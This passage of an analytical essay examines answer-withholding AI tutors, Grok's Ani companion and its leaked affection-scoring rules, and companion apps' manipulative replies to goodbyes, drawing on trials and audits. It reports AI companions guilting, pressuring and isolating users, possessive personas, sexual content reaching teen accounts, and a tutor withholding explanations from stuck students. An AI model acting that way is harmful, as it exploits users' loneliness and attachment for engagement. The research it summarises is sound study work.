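3. Explain any mistake. A student who thinks the slope is 2 should learn that it is 2/3, because the equation is not in the form that shows the slope directly.
4. Give more information if the student still struggles, up to the next step.
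5. Confirm a correct answer (here 2x − 3y + 13 = 0), and ask a student who reached it without guidance to explain it.

The model was instructed never to give the full solution and to ignore requests to drop these rules. In operant conditioning terms, the hints are meant to be the reinforcer, and showing one's work is the target behaviour.

Other tutors ration their help. *AI literacy over tool design* (2026) describes a programming coach with a limited number of hints. Some students used most of theirs on the first problems and had few left for the harder ones, while others finished the session with most of their hints unused.

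It is also hard to make a chatbot withhold answers reliably. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) reports that a prompt alone did not stop a tutor from giving in under pressure, and that the tutor's developers had to find and fix the failures one by one.

### The trial in a Turkish high school

Bastani and colleagues ran their trial in autumn 2023, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published it in 2025. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes across three grades took part. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15 per cent of the term's mathematics.

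In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they sat an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely matched a practice problem. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise with only their textbooks and notes, with GPT Tutor, or with GPT Base, which behaved like ordinary ChatGPT. Both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades.

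| Help during practice | Practice mark (out of 100) | Exam mark without help (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Each chatbot's marks are the textbook group's average plus that chatbot's estimated effect. Compared with the textbook group, GPT Base, the ordinary chatbot, raised practice marks by 48 per cent but lowered exam marks by 17 per cent. GPT Tutor raised practice marks by 127 per cent and left exam marks roughly unchanged, with a margin of error from a loss of about 9 per cent to a gain of about 7 per cent. GPT Tutor therefore avoided the harm GPT Base did, but there is no sign that it taught students more than a textbook.

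Students most often sent GPT Base some version of "What is the answer?" Bastani and colleagues conclude that students did worse mainly because they had copied answers instead of practising. When the researchers repeatedly asked GPT Base that question, it was right only 51 per cent of the time, so wrong answers might also have misled students. But its logical errors on a practice problem did not measurably lower marks on the matching exam problem.

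Students using GPT Tutor sent more messages per problem, and over the four sessions they increasingly asked for help or offered attempts. Conditioning would produce this pattern if hints reward attempts. However, no group got the same hints without having to show its work first. Comparisons of that kind isolated the effect of tokens at Anna State Hospital and of points at Draper. The students may simply have learned what the tutor could help them with.

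The students were also poor judges of their own learning. GPT Base users did not think they had learned less than the textbook group, and GPT Tutor users thought they had done significantly better. Students' complaints and praise are therefore weak evidence of whether a tutor works.

The trial covered one subject at one school and measured only short-term results. Dolan (2026) reports in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* that Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, also stressed that the team had tested a single tool with fairly simple instructions.

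### How much of the benefit comes from withholding

Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor refused to give answers, but its instructions also contained the correct solution and teachers' notes on common mistakes, so it rarely misled students. To isolate the effect of withholding answers, researchers would need to compare it with a tutor that had the same information but gave the answer on request. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* proposes a similar comparison, with an unaided test two weeks later.

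Two smaller studies come closer to testing withholding by itself, and they give it modest support at best. In *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance* (2026), data science students wrote hints. Those who had AI help straight away later scored 4.75 out of 10, those who had it after a delay scored 5.67, and those who had none scored 5.70. Delaying the help may have prevented a loss, but it produced no gain over having no AI. The comparison covers only 55 students, whom the researchers selected afterwards to even out differences in prior knowledge. The seven-week study of the hint budget found no difference in assignment marks between students with the coach and students with unrestricted AI, though those with the coach became more confident.

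Unrestricted AI does not always harm learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, and let a random half of the groups use any AI they liked. The students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others on a test without AI immediately afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later. By contrast, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports that AI use did harm. One of its experiments compared 349 people who solved fraction problems with GPT-5 before losing access to it with 318 who worked without AI throughout.

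How students use the AI probably explains much of this disagreement. Most of the undergraduates who used AI asked it to explain things, and only 9 per cent used it mainly to do the work for them. The gains faded for the students who had it write for them, though this comparison is weaker than the main result because students chose how to use the AI. In the Turkish trial, students could earn marks by copying a practice answer, and many did. The evidence fits a rule against giving finished answers to students who would copy them, but it gives much less reason to withhold explanations.

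Eastwood, Denny and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails or Roadblocks?*, randomly assigned 132 programming students to four versions of a tutor, none of which was supposed to give complete solutions. Two versions gave brief explanations, and two were Socratic, replying only with questions. One of each kind could see the problem and the student's code. Students rated the Socratic tutor that could see their code 3.5 out of 5 for helping them finish the tasks, compared with 4.1 to 4.3 for the others. A smaller share of its students could fully explain their solution afterwards than in any other group, although that difference could easily be due to chance. It is understandably irritating when a tutor can see a mistake and still replies with another question, and this study provides no evidence that the irritation helped students learn.

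### Who switches the mode on

OpenAI launched study mode for ChatGPT in July 2025. According to *Introducing study mode* (2025), it runs on written instructions to use guiding questions, hints and quizzes, and students can switch it on and off during a conversation. Parents and schools have since gained ways to switch it on for students. The table draws on OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT* and Microsoft's *Lock Copilot Chat to just Study and Learn Agent's tutoring mode*.

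| Setting | Who switches it on | Can the student switch it off? | What it does not cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study mode on an ordinary account | The student | Yes | Any chat where the student leaves it off |
| Study hours on a teenager's account | The teenager or a linked parent | If a parent manages the schedule, the teenager has to ask them to change it | Existing chats, custom chatbots and Projects |
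| Required study mode in ChatGPT Edu, the version for institutions | An administrator | No, because the selector disappears | Custom chatbots and Projects |
| Locked Copilot Chat, which Microsoft announced in November 2026 | The school's IT staff | No | Microsoft aims to close direct links and previous chats too |

OpenAI also nudges teenagers towards study mode. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes reminders that appear when someone seems to be taking a shortcut with homework. The company told Engadget that randomised trials of study mode showed gains, but declined to give figures (*ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*).

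A student who turns on study mode restricts themselves and can stop at any time, so this does not seem coercive. A school that imposes the mode need not be coercing anyone either. Teachers have long kept answer keys from students, and nobody has a right to have a chatbot do their homework. If the school offered no chatbot before, one that withholds answers still gives students something extra. But the school would be withholding something it owes students if it used the chatbot to replace a teacher who would have explained the problem.

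Locks can also restrict more than their purpose requires. Microsoft's will stop students from using any other agent or feature, so even a student who wants help planning a club event will get the tutor. Microsoft says it is responding to "strong customer demand", but the customers are schools, whose interest in stopping cheating only partly overlaps with students' interest in learning.

Students disagree about how much choice they want. In *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails* (Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 885 programming students were given a tutor with a "See Solution" button. Half never pressed it, and 14 per cent pressed it for all three problems. Some used the solution to check their work or to reason backwards from it. Others said they pressed it out of laziness, and one wrote "don't give us the option to be lazy." Students who pressed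 it every time averaged 66 on supervised exams, compared with 73 for those who never did. They may have pressed it because they were already struggling, so the difference does not show that the button hurt them.

The student who asked for no option to be lazy wants a promise that is hard to revoke, which Wexler considered for patients who doubted their own willpower. Study hours are a mild version of such a promise when teenagers set the schedule themselves. A lock set by a school applies equally to the student who wanted the restriction and the one who was only checking their work.

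### Students who go elsewhere

Restricting one chatbot does little if students can open another. In the experiment by Eastwood and colleagues, 20 of the 132 students did so, and 17 of them complained that the tutor gave inadequate guidance. The true rate was probably higher, because the researchers left out students who never used the tutor. A few students with the hint budget looked at the screens of classmates who had unrestricted AI. Opening another chatbot is much like withdrawing assent, and is a reason to ask what was wrong with the tutor's help.

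*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found signs of the same thing on a larger scale. After ChatGPT's release, students' retention in supervised tests declined on questions that AI can easily answer, relative to questions it cannot. In unsupervised tests, the odds of a correct answer on those questions rose by 85 per cent, presumably because students were asking AI.

Defenders of tutor modes reply that better hints will keep students from leaving. The complaints make this plausible, but the four tutors did not differ significantly in how many students left. There is better evidence for supervising students while they practice. In Turkey, a teacher and another member of staff made sure that nobody opened other websites, so the good result for GPT Tutor applies to withholding answers in a supervised classroom. At home, a lock will mostly restrict students who have no other device or account.

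### When a student needs the answer

Some students will try everything and remain stuck. GPT Tutor's instructions made no exception for them, whereas *StudentSim* argues that a tutor should give a student who keeps failing the answer and the reason for it. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) reports no known earlier study of whether tutors that withhold answers adapt their help as a student stays stuck. In a trial in British schools, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors checked the AI's messages and approved most of them unchanged, but stepped in when a student lost patience with its questions. Kapoor and colleagues suggest releasing the solution after a student has been stuck for a long time. This seems better than never releasing it, though a student could wait out the delay, as Wexler feared patients would.

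Deadlines are a weaker reason to unlock answers. Several of Kapoor's students pressed the button because they were short of time, and one said they would otherwise have made a genuine attempt. But the school usually sets both the deadline and the lock, so it can give such a student another day. The student then still gets the practice, which they would miss if they were given the answer just to hand the work in on time.

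Disability is a stronger reason to lift the restriction, though none of these trials was designed to test it. Students whose Socratic tutor could not see their code sent an average of 11 messages per problem, at least roughly twice as many as the other groups. For someone who finds typing painful or reads slowly, that could make a short exercise take all evening. If the school has a duty to adapt its teaching for that student, the duty may include giving direct explanations, which the restriction blocks. The student needs someone who can lift it quickly. In ChatGPT Edu that person is the workspace administrator, who may never have met the student, so schools would do better to give teachers that power.

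## Grok's companions and their affection score

In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added animated companions to its chatbot, Grok. The best known is Ani, a blonde anime character who plays the user's girlfriend. The app scores how the user talks to Ani, and a high enough score changes her tone of voice and unlocks a more revealing outfit.

Musk announced the companions on 14 July as a feature for paying subscribers, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Turns His AI Into a Flirty Anime Girlfriend*. Adepu's *How to Talk with Ani Using Grok Companion Mode* lists the price as $30 or $300 a month, though the Tom's Guide reviewer in *I tried Grok's new companion feature* got access for free on an iPhone. Euronews (2025) reported that xAI was also hiring an engineer to work on "waifus", fictional characters who become romantic partners.

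### What the leaked settings contain

xAI appears never to have explained the score in public, so the details come from leaks and from users. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website was exposing the written instructions behind its characters, including Ani. TechCrunch covered the leak on 18 August 2025, according to OECD's *Leaked Grok AI Prompts Reveal Risky and Harmful Personas* (2025). A copy of Ani's instructions, *xAI Ani System Prompt*, tells the model to play a jealous, codependent girlfriend who expects the user's "undivided adoration" and turns cold when someone is rude.

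That copy does not include the scoring rules, which come from *Grok Companion Extracted Params*, an undated settings file that the user cyoungberg posted on GitHub, a code-sharing site. xAI does not seem to have confirmed the file, but there is good reason to think it is genuine. It pairs each range of scores with an instruction about Ani's voice, and the other copy contains one of these instructions word for word. A Chinese translation on the same page has the instruction for the next range up, as if someone had copied the prompt again after gaining points.

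The settings imply that the score works like this:

1. The user speaks or types, and the model replies as Ani.
2. A separate prompt asks a language model to grade the exchange and choose a change to the "relationship meter".
3. The app applies the change to a total between 0 and 100.
4. The total selects the instruction about Ani's voice for the next reply.

Ani's voice is a bit sad at affection scores from 0 to 5, and happy and curious from 6 to 35. It is soft and light-hearted from 36 to 60 and "velvety" from 61 to 75, where Ani also expects better compliments. Above 75, Ani is open to sexual topics.

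The file has three sets of grading rules, for the neutral, interested and intimate stages:

| What the user does | Neutral | Interested | Intimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greets Ani | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks about Ani's life or personality | +1 to +3 | +2 to +4 | +2 to +4 |
| Talks about their own life, hardships or dreams | +1 to +3 | +2 to +4 | +1 to +2 |
| Makes a light romantic remark | +5 to +10 | +6 to +12 | +2 to +4 |
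| Makes a sexual compliment | No separate rule | No separate rule | +5 to +10 |
| Behaves inappropriately for the stage | −5 to −10 | −8 to −14 | No separate rule |
| Is rude or obnoxious | −3 to −8 | −4 to −10 | −5 to −10 |
| Asks Ani to perform an action | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A user who wants to keep gaining points quickly has to change what they say. Light romance earns the most points in the first two stages, but in the last it earns less than half as many, and sexual compliments earn the most. Behaviour analysts call this shaping, which means rewarding one step towards a behaviour and then requiring the next. xAI may only have wanted to imitate courtship, but the scoring rewards the same changes in what users say either way.

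### Level 3 or level 5

User guides give a different range, from −10 to +15. CyberLink's *Complete Guide to Ani* and Adepu both present this as the range of the total score. That is almost certainly wrong, because CyberLink's own table awards up to 10 points for one sweet compliment, so two compliments could reach the maximum. AI Companion Blog (2026), an anonymous user's diary, treats it as the range for a single message. This is more plausible, but the extracted rules run from −14 to +12.

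The sources also disagree about which level unlocks the outfit. In the extracted settings, the request to change clothes stays locked until level 3, which takes 200 points. The relationship meter stops at 100, so the app presumably keeps a second total, but the file does not show how users add to it. On launch day, users claimed to have found a "spicy" mode at level 5, according to Know Your Meme's *Grok Ani AI Companion*. Tech Dev Notes' *Ani*, a fan page from August 2025, lists six outfits and says that lingerie unlocks at level 5. xAI may have changed the threshold. CyberLink adds that level 5 brings exclusive replies and animations, but it is unclear what the other levels unlock, if anything.

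### A short conversation, scored

Suppose a user starts with 30 points, in the neutral stage. The grading model sets the exact size of each change within the ranges the rules permit, so the changes below are plausible examples.

| What the user does | Change | Total | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says hello | +1 | 31 | Neutral |
| Asks about Ani's childhood dog | +3 | 34 | Neutral |
| Confides that they have lost their job | +3 | 37 | Interested |
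| Says that Ani is the best part of their week | +9 | 46 | Interested |
| Asks Ani to spin around | 0 | 46 | Interested |
| Repeats the compliment word for word | −2 | 44 | Interested |
| Snaps at Ani to be quiet | −10 | 34 | Neutral |

The sixth row applies a rule that deducts 1 to 3 points for repetition and exists only in the interested stage. The rule may have been a response to people who pasted in the same flirtatious lines to raise their score. The compliment added three times as many points as the news about the job, and one angry outburst put the user back in the neutral stage.

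Ani's affection system has the same parts as a hospital token economy. The target behaviours are attention, flattery and confidences, whereas at Anna State Hospital they were self-care and ward jobs. Points serve as tokens, and the back-up reinforcers are a warmer voice and new clothes.

But the patients at Anna spent their tokens, whereas Ani's users only have to reach a threshold. This makes the score closer to the levels in the START prison programme, which prisoners could also lose. Anna's attendants also had objective criteria, while Ani's grader awards points for a romantic remark "depending on sincerity", a judgment users can't check.

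It is also unclear how much the score matters to users. The Tom's Guide reviewer found that Ani responded with "an aggressive amount of love" whatever he said. If users get affection whatever they say, the points control little besides the voice and outfit, and would give users little reason to behave differently.

### What Common Sense Media found

Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) is the most thorough outside test. The organisation, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, tested Grok from November 2025 to 22 January 2026. Its testers set up accounts for users aged 13 to 17, gave both true and false ages in the app, and tried free and paid plans. They found that:

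- Keeping up a "streak" unlocked clothing for a companion.
- Time spent talking, and doing things the companion "likes", raised the relationship level.
- The app sent notifications inviting users to continue conversations, including sexual ones.
- Companions were possessive and compared themselves with the user's real friends.

A streak usually counts consecutive days of use, so missing one day can erase the user's progress. It rewards users for coming back, which benefits the company more obviously than their being kind to Ani does. The possessive replies match the leaked instructions, so they seem to be part of the design.

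Common Sense Media concluded that these features create dependency, but it inferred this from their design. Its testers did not measure whether streaks or levels made anyone use Grok more. The assessment gives examples without counting how often they occurred, and it often discusses the companions together, so some findings may not apply to Ani. The organisation also warned that its test accounts may have missed some harmful replies.

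### What had changed by late 2026

CyberLink reports in an undated guide that xAI temporarily disabled outfit changes because of concerns about Ani's provocative appearance. Users who had already reached the required level then had points that no longer unlocked anything. This is a trivial version of what happened to the START prisoners whose transfers were delayed.

Affection levels still existed in spring 2026, if AI Companion Blog's diary is accurate. Its author reached level 5 in March and took a two-week break in April. Afterward the level was intact, but Ani's memory no longer included three important personal details the author had shared in March. One anonymous diary is thin evidence, but it shows how the app could keep a user's affection level while losing what the user had said.

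The *Terms of Service* (2026) of the company, now called SpaceXSI, were updated on 12 October. They send most disputes to courts in two Texas counties and have users give up class actions where the law allows. A user who thinks the grader is unfair therefore has little practical chance of outside review. The company also has a commercial reason to keep its adult features. Bell (2026) reports in *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* that adult uses made up "well over half" of Grok's traffic.

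Apple is requiring companion apps that offer romantic or sexual interactions to carry an 18+ rating by 12 January 2027, according to Tech Times UK's *Apple Cracks Down on AI Girlfriends and Boyfriends With Shock 18+ Rule* (2026). Grok's app was rated 13+ when Common Sense Media tested it.

There is little evidence that other companion apps grade conversations in the same way. Replika, an older app, charged money for intimacy instead. According to Mozilla's *Replika*, in February 2024 the app sold a "Romantic Partner" status that unlocked topics and calls, and subscribers did not have to say anything affectionate to get it.

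### Whether it is just a dating game

Romance games have scored players for decades, and Ani's resemblance to them is probably deliberate. Ferra.ru's *Илон Маск потребовал у сотрудниц xAI внешность и голос* (2025), summarising a Wall Street Journal report, says that Musk personally oversaw Ani's creation and compares the character to Japanese dating simulators. Another game, a role-playing game documented in lyeeedar's *Relationship System*, sorts its characters into hostile, neutral, friendly and intimate. Gifts can earn approval points, and the intimate tier brings the greatest benefits, but few people would say that this game coerces its players.

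The same defence works for an adult who chooses to play with Ani. Users have no right to see the character change clothes, so the locked outfit is an offer on either baseline. They can close the app, and even a score of zero only makes the voice a bit sad. The early rules also reward curiosity and kindness and penalise crude remarks, so a shy person might practise good manners. Those manners probably wouldn't carry over to a real date, since few children used "bungo" with a stranger, and the intimate stage rewards different behaviour.

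The defence assumes that the user is an adult, but Grok did little to check. In January 2026 its website didn't ask for the user's age, and its app accepted whatever birth date the user typed. Teenagers who gave their real age were supposed to get only Good Rudi, a red panda. Common Sense Media's testers found that in long conversations even Good Rudi began to answer in the adult companions' voices, with sexual content. Parental consent would be hard to defend for a programme like this one, and Grok had no meaningful way to check for it. Apple's age rating may keep some teenagers from downloading the app, but it doesn't cover the website.

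Secrecy is a weaker objection. Ani's users can see that an outfit is locked but not how the app grades them, whereas lyeeedar's game marks each relationship with a coloured border. But many players enjoy working out hidden rules, and guides to Ani's scoring soon appeared online.

More troubling, Ani's users can earn points by describing their actual hardships, whereas a player in a dating game usually picks a line that a writer has supplied about an invented life. CyberLink's suggested phrases for raising the score include "I feel a bit lonely tonight" and one telling Ani that its way of speaking might be addictive. Some people will type these without meaning them, much as Eliza's users said "please" to get the weather. Someone who really is lonely earns the same points and gets practice in taking their troubles to the app.

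When teenage test accounts shared worrying feelings, the companions tended to offer more companionship and did not direct them to a parent, a counsellor or a crisis line. That makes rewarding such confidences more concerning. The points could strengthen a user's attachment to Ani, though no one seems to have tested whether they do.

The score as extracted is not coercive conditioning, even for a lonely adult, because a user with no points can still talk to Ani. If xAI made replies depend on the score, a user who relied on those conversations could lose them after being rude for one evening.

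## Companion apps that make it hard to say goodbye

Grok's companions send notifications to bring users back, and some other companion apps pressure users who are about to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how six apps reply to a goodbye and whether such replies keep people talking.

Researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Users did so in 23 per cent of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12 per cent of conversations with two newer companions. In very long conversations the share could exceed half, so the most engaged users often signal that they are about to leave. A company that earns money from advertising or subscriptions has a reason to try to keep them talking at that moment.

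### The audit of 1,200 goodbyes

The researchers tested PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish. In each conversation, a language model played the user for four exchanges and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." The team collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the researchers judged which were manipulative. The paper's abstract calls the goodbyes "real farewells", although a language model sent them.

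| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that it is too soon to go | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Claiming to be hurt | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% |
| Pressing for an answer | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| Dangling a reward | "I took a selfie today … Do you want to see it?" | 16% |
| Pretending to hold the user back | "No, you're not going", after grabbing the user's arm | 13% |
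| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on with the conversation | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent, presumably because some replies used more than one tactic.

Manipulative replies made up 59 per cent of the total on PolyBuzz, 57 per cent on Talkie, 31 per cent on Replika, 26.5 per cent on Character.ai and 13.5 per cent on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app, had none. The paper's average of 37 per cent excludes Flourish, and the average with it included is 31 per cent.

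Every conversation in the audit was short and started afresh, so the audit shows that these apps use the tactics on newcomers, but not how they treat someone who has used them for two years. It also can't show who is responsible. Character.ai's users create its characters, so some of the clinginess there may come from whoever wrote the character. That is less likely for Replika, which gives each user a single companion. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies come from developers' instructions or from training alone, as happened in the experiments with simulated thumbs-ups.

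### What kept people talking

The team then ran three online experiments with nearly 3,500 American adults (3,300 according to the abstract). In one of them, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then had to send a goodbye. Jessie answered with either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative replies. Participants could then end the conversation with a button or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

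The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment, in which 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated whether they would stop using such an app. The plain goodbye in that experiment was more neutral.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Average messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
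| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Presses for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Suggests it is too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Claims to be hurt | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the plain goodbye. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, can only refer to the number of messages, and it is so large mainly because hardly anyone wrote back after a plain goodbye. The most effective reply kept people 82 seconds longer. Some of that extra time was almost automatic, because Jessie had promised to say one more thing and people had to answer to hear it.

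Participants also rated how they had felt when the reply arrived. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after "one more thing". Anger was associated with more messages and more words after all five replies, but not with more time, which fits people sending a quick protest. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the increase. The remaining experiment, with 1,160 people, gave similar results. "One more thing" raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 out of 100 and left enjoyment at about 57. It worked as well after five minutes of chat as after 15.

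Politeness seems to have mattered too. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had written back. In these, 75 per cent of people repeated that they were leaving and 43 per cent were courteous about it. One participant asked, "Are you threatening me?" Another, after Jessie had grabbed their arm, offered to talk again after eight that evening.

The grab, the claim of hurt and the demand for an answer made people significantly more inclined to quit the app, but the "one more thing" reply did not. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are bad at noticing this kind of manipulation. But participants in his experiment rated it as more manipulative than a plain goodbye, so they may have noticed it and not much minded. Noticing probably offers some protection. In the summary of a talk on *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas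 (2026) reports that curiosity is less likely to keep people from leaving if they perceive an intent to manipulate.

### Promised selfies and staged distress

A chatbot that mentions a selfie when a user says goodbye is promising a reward for staying. The promise works because the mention also makes users feel they would miss something by leaving, when a moment earlier they didn't know about the selfie. Users who leave anyway lose nothing they had, so the promise is an offer, though a dishonest one if the chatbot has no selfie to show.

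"I exist solely for you" works differently. It makes the user uncomfortable, and the user can relieve that discomfort by staying to comfort the chatbot. If users then stay more often, that is negative reinforcement. Jessie's version mostly annoyed people, but they had known Jessie for only 15 minutes, and De Freitas and colleagues suspect that guilt needs a closer relationship. An interview in *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, a 2026 workshop paper by Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, supports this. A user whose companion often begged not to be abandoned sometimes comforted it and sometimes pressed the button for a different reply, but felt bad about pressing it.

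A chatbot that ignores a goodbye withholds the acknowledgement that politely closes a conversation, so the user must repeat the goodbye or leave abruptly. It does this without promising or threatening anything. The Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) says that all six tactics kept people longer, but the experiments did not test ignoring the goodbye.

None of this is yet evidence of conditioning, which would require a change in how people behave at later goodbyes. A user who meets emotional pressure at every goodbye might learn to stay longer, or might equally learn to close the app without saying anything. De Freitas and colleagues list repeated exposure among the questions still to study.

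Hiniker and colleagues place such replies in a wider group of "relationship-based deceptive patterns", designs that exploit people's urge to build and tend relationships in order to serve the product's interests. They describe seven:

- picking arguments
- isolating the user from other people
- faking intimacy
- endlessly coaxing the user to continue
- asking the user for care
- praising too much
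- making users doubt their own judgement

Arguments started by the companion come closest to withholding something until the user pays. Some users said that their companion accused them of not really loving it, and that the resulting argument used up their free messages, so they had to pay or watch advertisements to finish it. Hiniker and colleagues drew their examples from interviews and diaries of people in AI relationships, the ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and test chats on Character.ai. They did not count how often each pattern occurred.

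Apps can also use buttons to pressure users into staying. 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative 'Dark Patterns' of AI Chatbots* describes research by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, which found that the app Cute AI showed users a plea to stay with two buttons, "no problem" and "still leave cruelly". The researchers recommend that companies stop using simulated distress or guilt as the default response to a goodbye. Flourish's 200 ordinary farewells suggest that companies can do this.

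### Closing the app and giving up the companion

The obvious objection is that users can close the app whenever they like. An imaginary hand on the arm is not a credible threat, which Nozick requires for coercion. The most effective tactic delayed people by less than a minute and a half, whereas a prisoner who refused to take part in START usually waited a year to get out.

This reply is mostly right for a single conversation. It is weaker for someone who goes through these goodbyes several times a day or has a pressing reason to leave. In one chat that Hiniker and colleagues collected, a user told a romantic companion about a nine o'clock curfew, and it answered that a few more minutes wouldn't hurt.

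A user who closes the app can also return to the companion tomorrow, but giving it up for good means losing the shared history and, for some people, their main source of company. Goldiamond counts degrees of freedom as the number of options minus one, so a user who can talk to three friends and a chatbot has three, and a user with only the chatbot has none.

### When Replika changed

In February 2023, the company behind Replika removed erotic role-play from the app, and many users lost part of a romantic relationship with their companion. An earlier study by De Freitas had found that about half of Replika's users had such a relationship, according to the Harvard Gazette. Users could still open the app and their accounts, but *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) says that some concluded their companion was no longer the same one.

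*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas and others, 2024) compared Reddit posts from before and after the change. Afterwards, users wrote more about sadness, loss, mental health problems, refunds and their anger at the company. The comparison covers only active Reddit users, and people who didn't mind the change had little reason to post. The comparison also can't rule out other causes.

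Users had reacted similarly to a different loss in December 2020, when an update wiped much of what their companions had learned about them. *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026), which analyses posts from Replika's Reddit community, describes their response as grief rather than inconvenience. Users had to rebuild intimacy from scratch, much as a patient might have to earn back confiscated tokens. Complaints about lost continuity were the smallest category in the analysis, with 866 records, but the paper describes them as arguably the most painful per incident.

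*A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) compares this kind of grief to bereavement and adds that people who mourn a chatbot get much less sympathy than other mourners. In *Chatbot attachment issues*, Boles (2026) reports a newer study that also found that some users grieved after a companion's personality changed.

Replika's removal of romantic features in 2023 was not conditioning, because users could not get their old companions back by behaving differently. But it showed how much some users had to lose. A company would have considerable power over such users if it made access to their companions depend on their conduct. Users who had paid for romance also had some claim to it, so the removal arguably left them below the baseline.

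But these users did not choose to leave. Someone who quits voluntarily may have grown bored or met a partner, so leaving is probably less painful for most people than the grief after a forced change suggests. A change can even make leaving easier. Some people told Hiniker and colleagues that after an upgrade "it doesn't feel like my relationship at all anymore", which frustrated them but also loosened their attachment. The researchers suggest giving users a team of chatbots from the start, so that losing any one of them is easier.

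### Attachment, addiction or neither

Researchers disagree about what to call these bonds. *Human-AI attachment* sets out the classic definition of attachment, in which an attachment figure comforts a person in distress and gives them the confidence to explore, and separation from that figure is upsetting. The Replika posts are evidence of distress at separation, but they don't establish that Replika comforted users in distress or gave them the confidence to explore.

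*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. The reviewers accept that people form meaningful connections with these systems, but conclude that the studies do not show true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. According to the HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*, De Freitas argues, by contrast, that attachment theory is already the right framework for explaining these relationships.

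Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, distinguishes emotional closeness from dependence, which requires impaired control or harm to the person's life. By this definition, someone can talk to a companion every evening and miss it on holiday without being dependent on it.

PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* reports that some users described failed attempts to quit and distress when they could not get access. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* cites a survey of 123 Replika users in which those who rated the relationship more highly also showed more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. The survey recruited participants from social media groups about companion chatbots, where the most devoted users are likely to gather.

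The measures are also weak. According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, many questionnaires adapt older scales for social media or smartphone addiction, and some may confuse emotional dependence with reliance on a useful tool. A person who feels lost without a chatbot may miss its company or may only need it for work. Yan found no strong causal evidence in any of 22 empirical studies, though he selected and graded them without a second reviewer.

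Leaving a companion app can be painful even though addiction has not been proven. People can find it very hard to leave a friend or a home town without being addicted to either. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an October 2026 editorial, proposes the term "AI attachment dysregulation" for cases where someone repeatedly fails to adapt to changes in a particular AI relationship and their daily life suffers. The editorial presents this as a hypothesis to test, and one open question is how to tell such cases from an understandable response to loss.

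### Who can leave easily

Leaving a companion app is probably easy for most casual users. A person who has friends and has used the app for only a few weeks gives up little by deleting it. Leaving is likely hardest for heavy users who are isolated. AIBM (2025), an American institute that studies boys and men, says the risk seems to concentrate in this group and cites evidence of withdrawal-like symptoms when services shut down.

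How far the apps cause the isolation is less clear. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a meta-analysis of 21 papers that linked chatbot use and loneliness in both directions. Lonely people may seek out chatbots, and chatbots may leave some of them lonelier. In one chat that Hiniker and colleagues saw, the chatbot encouraged a user to cut off contact with someone and suggested wording for the message. A company whose product regularly does this would resemble the employer in Zimmerman's example who blocked the boats.

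None of these studies directly measured how quitting by choice affects users. Researchers could test this better by recruiting regular users who are willing to stop for a month, randomly assigning half of them to stop straight away, and comparing the two groups' mood, loneliness and contact with other people. They could also record how many went back early. The most dependent users might refuse to take part, or might need support that would change the result, so even a good trial could underestimate the harm to them.

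## Laws on AI systems that reward and punish users

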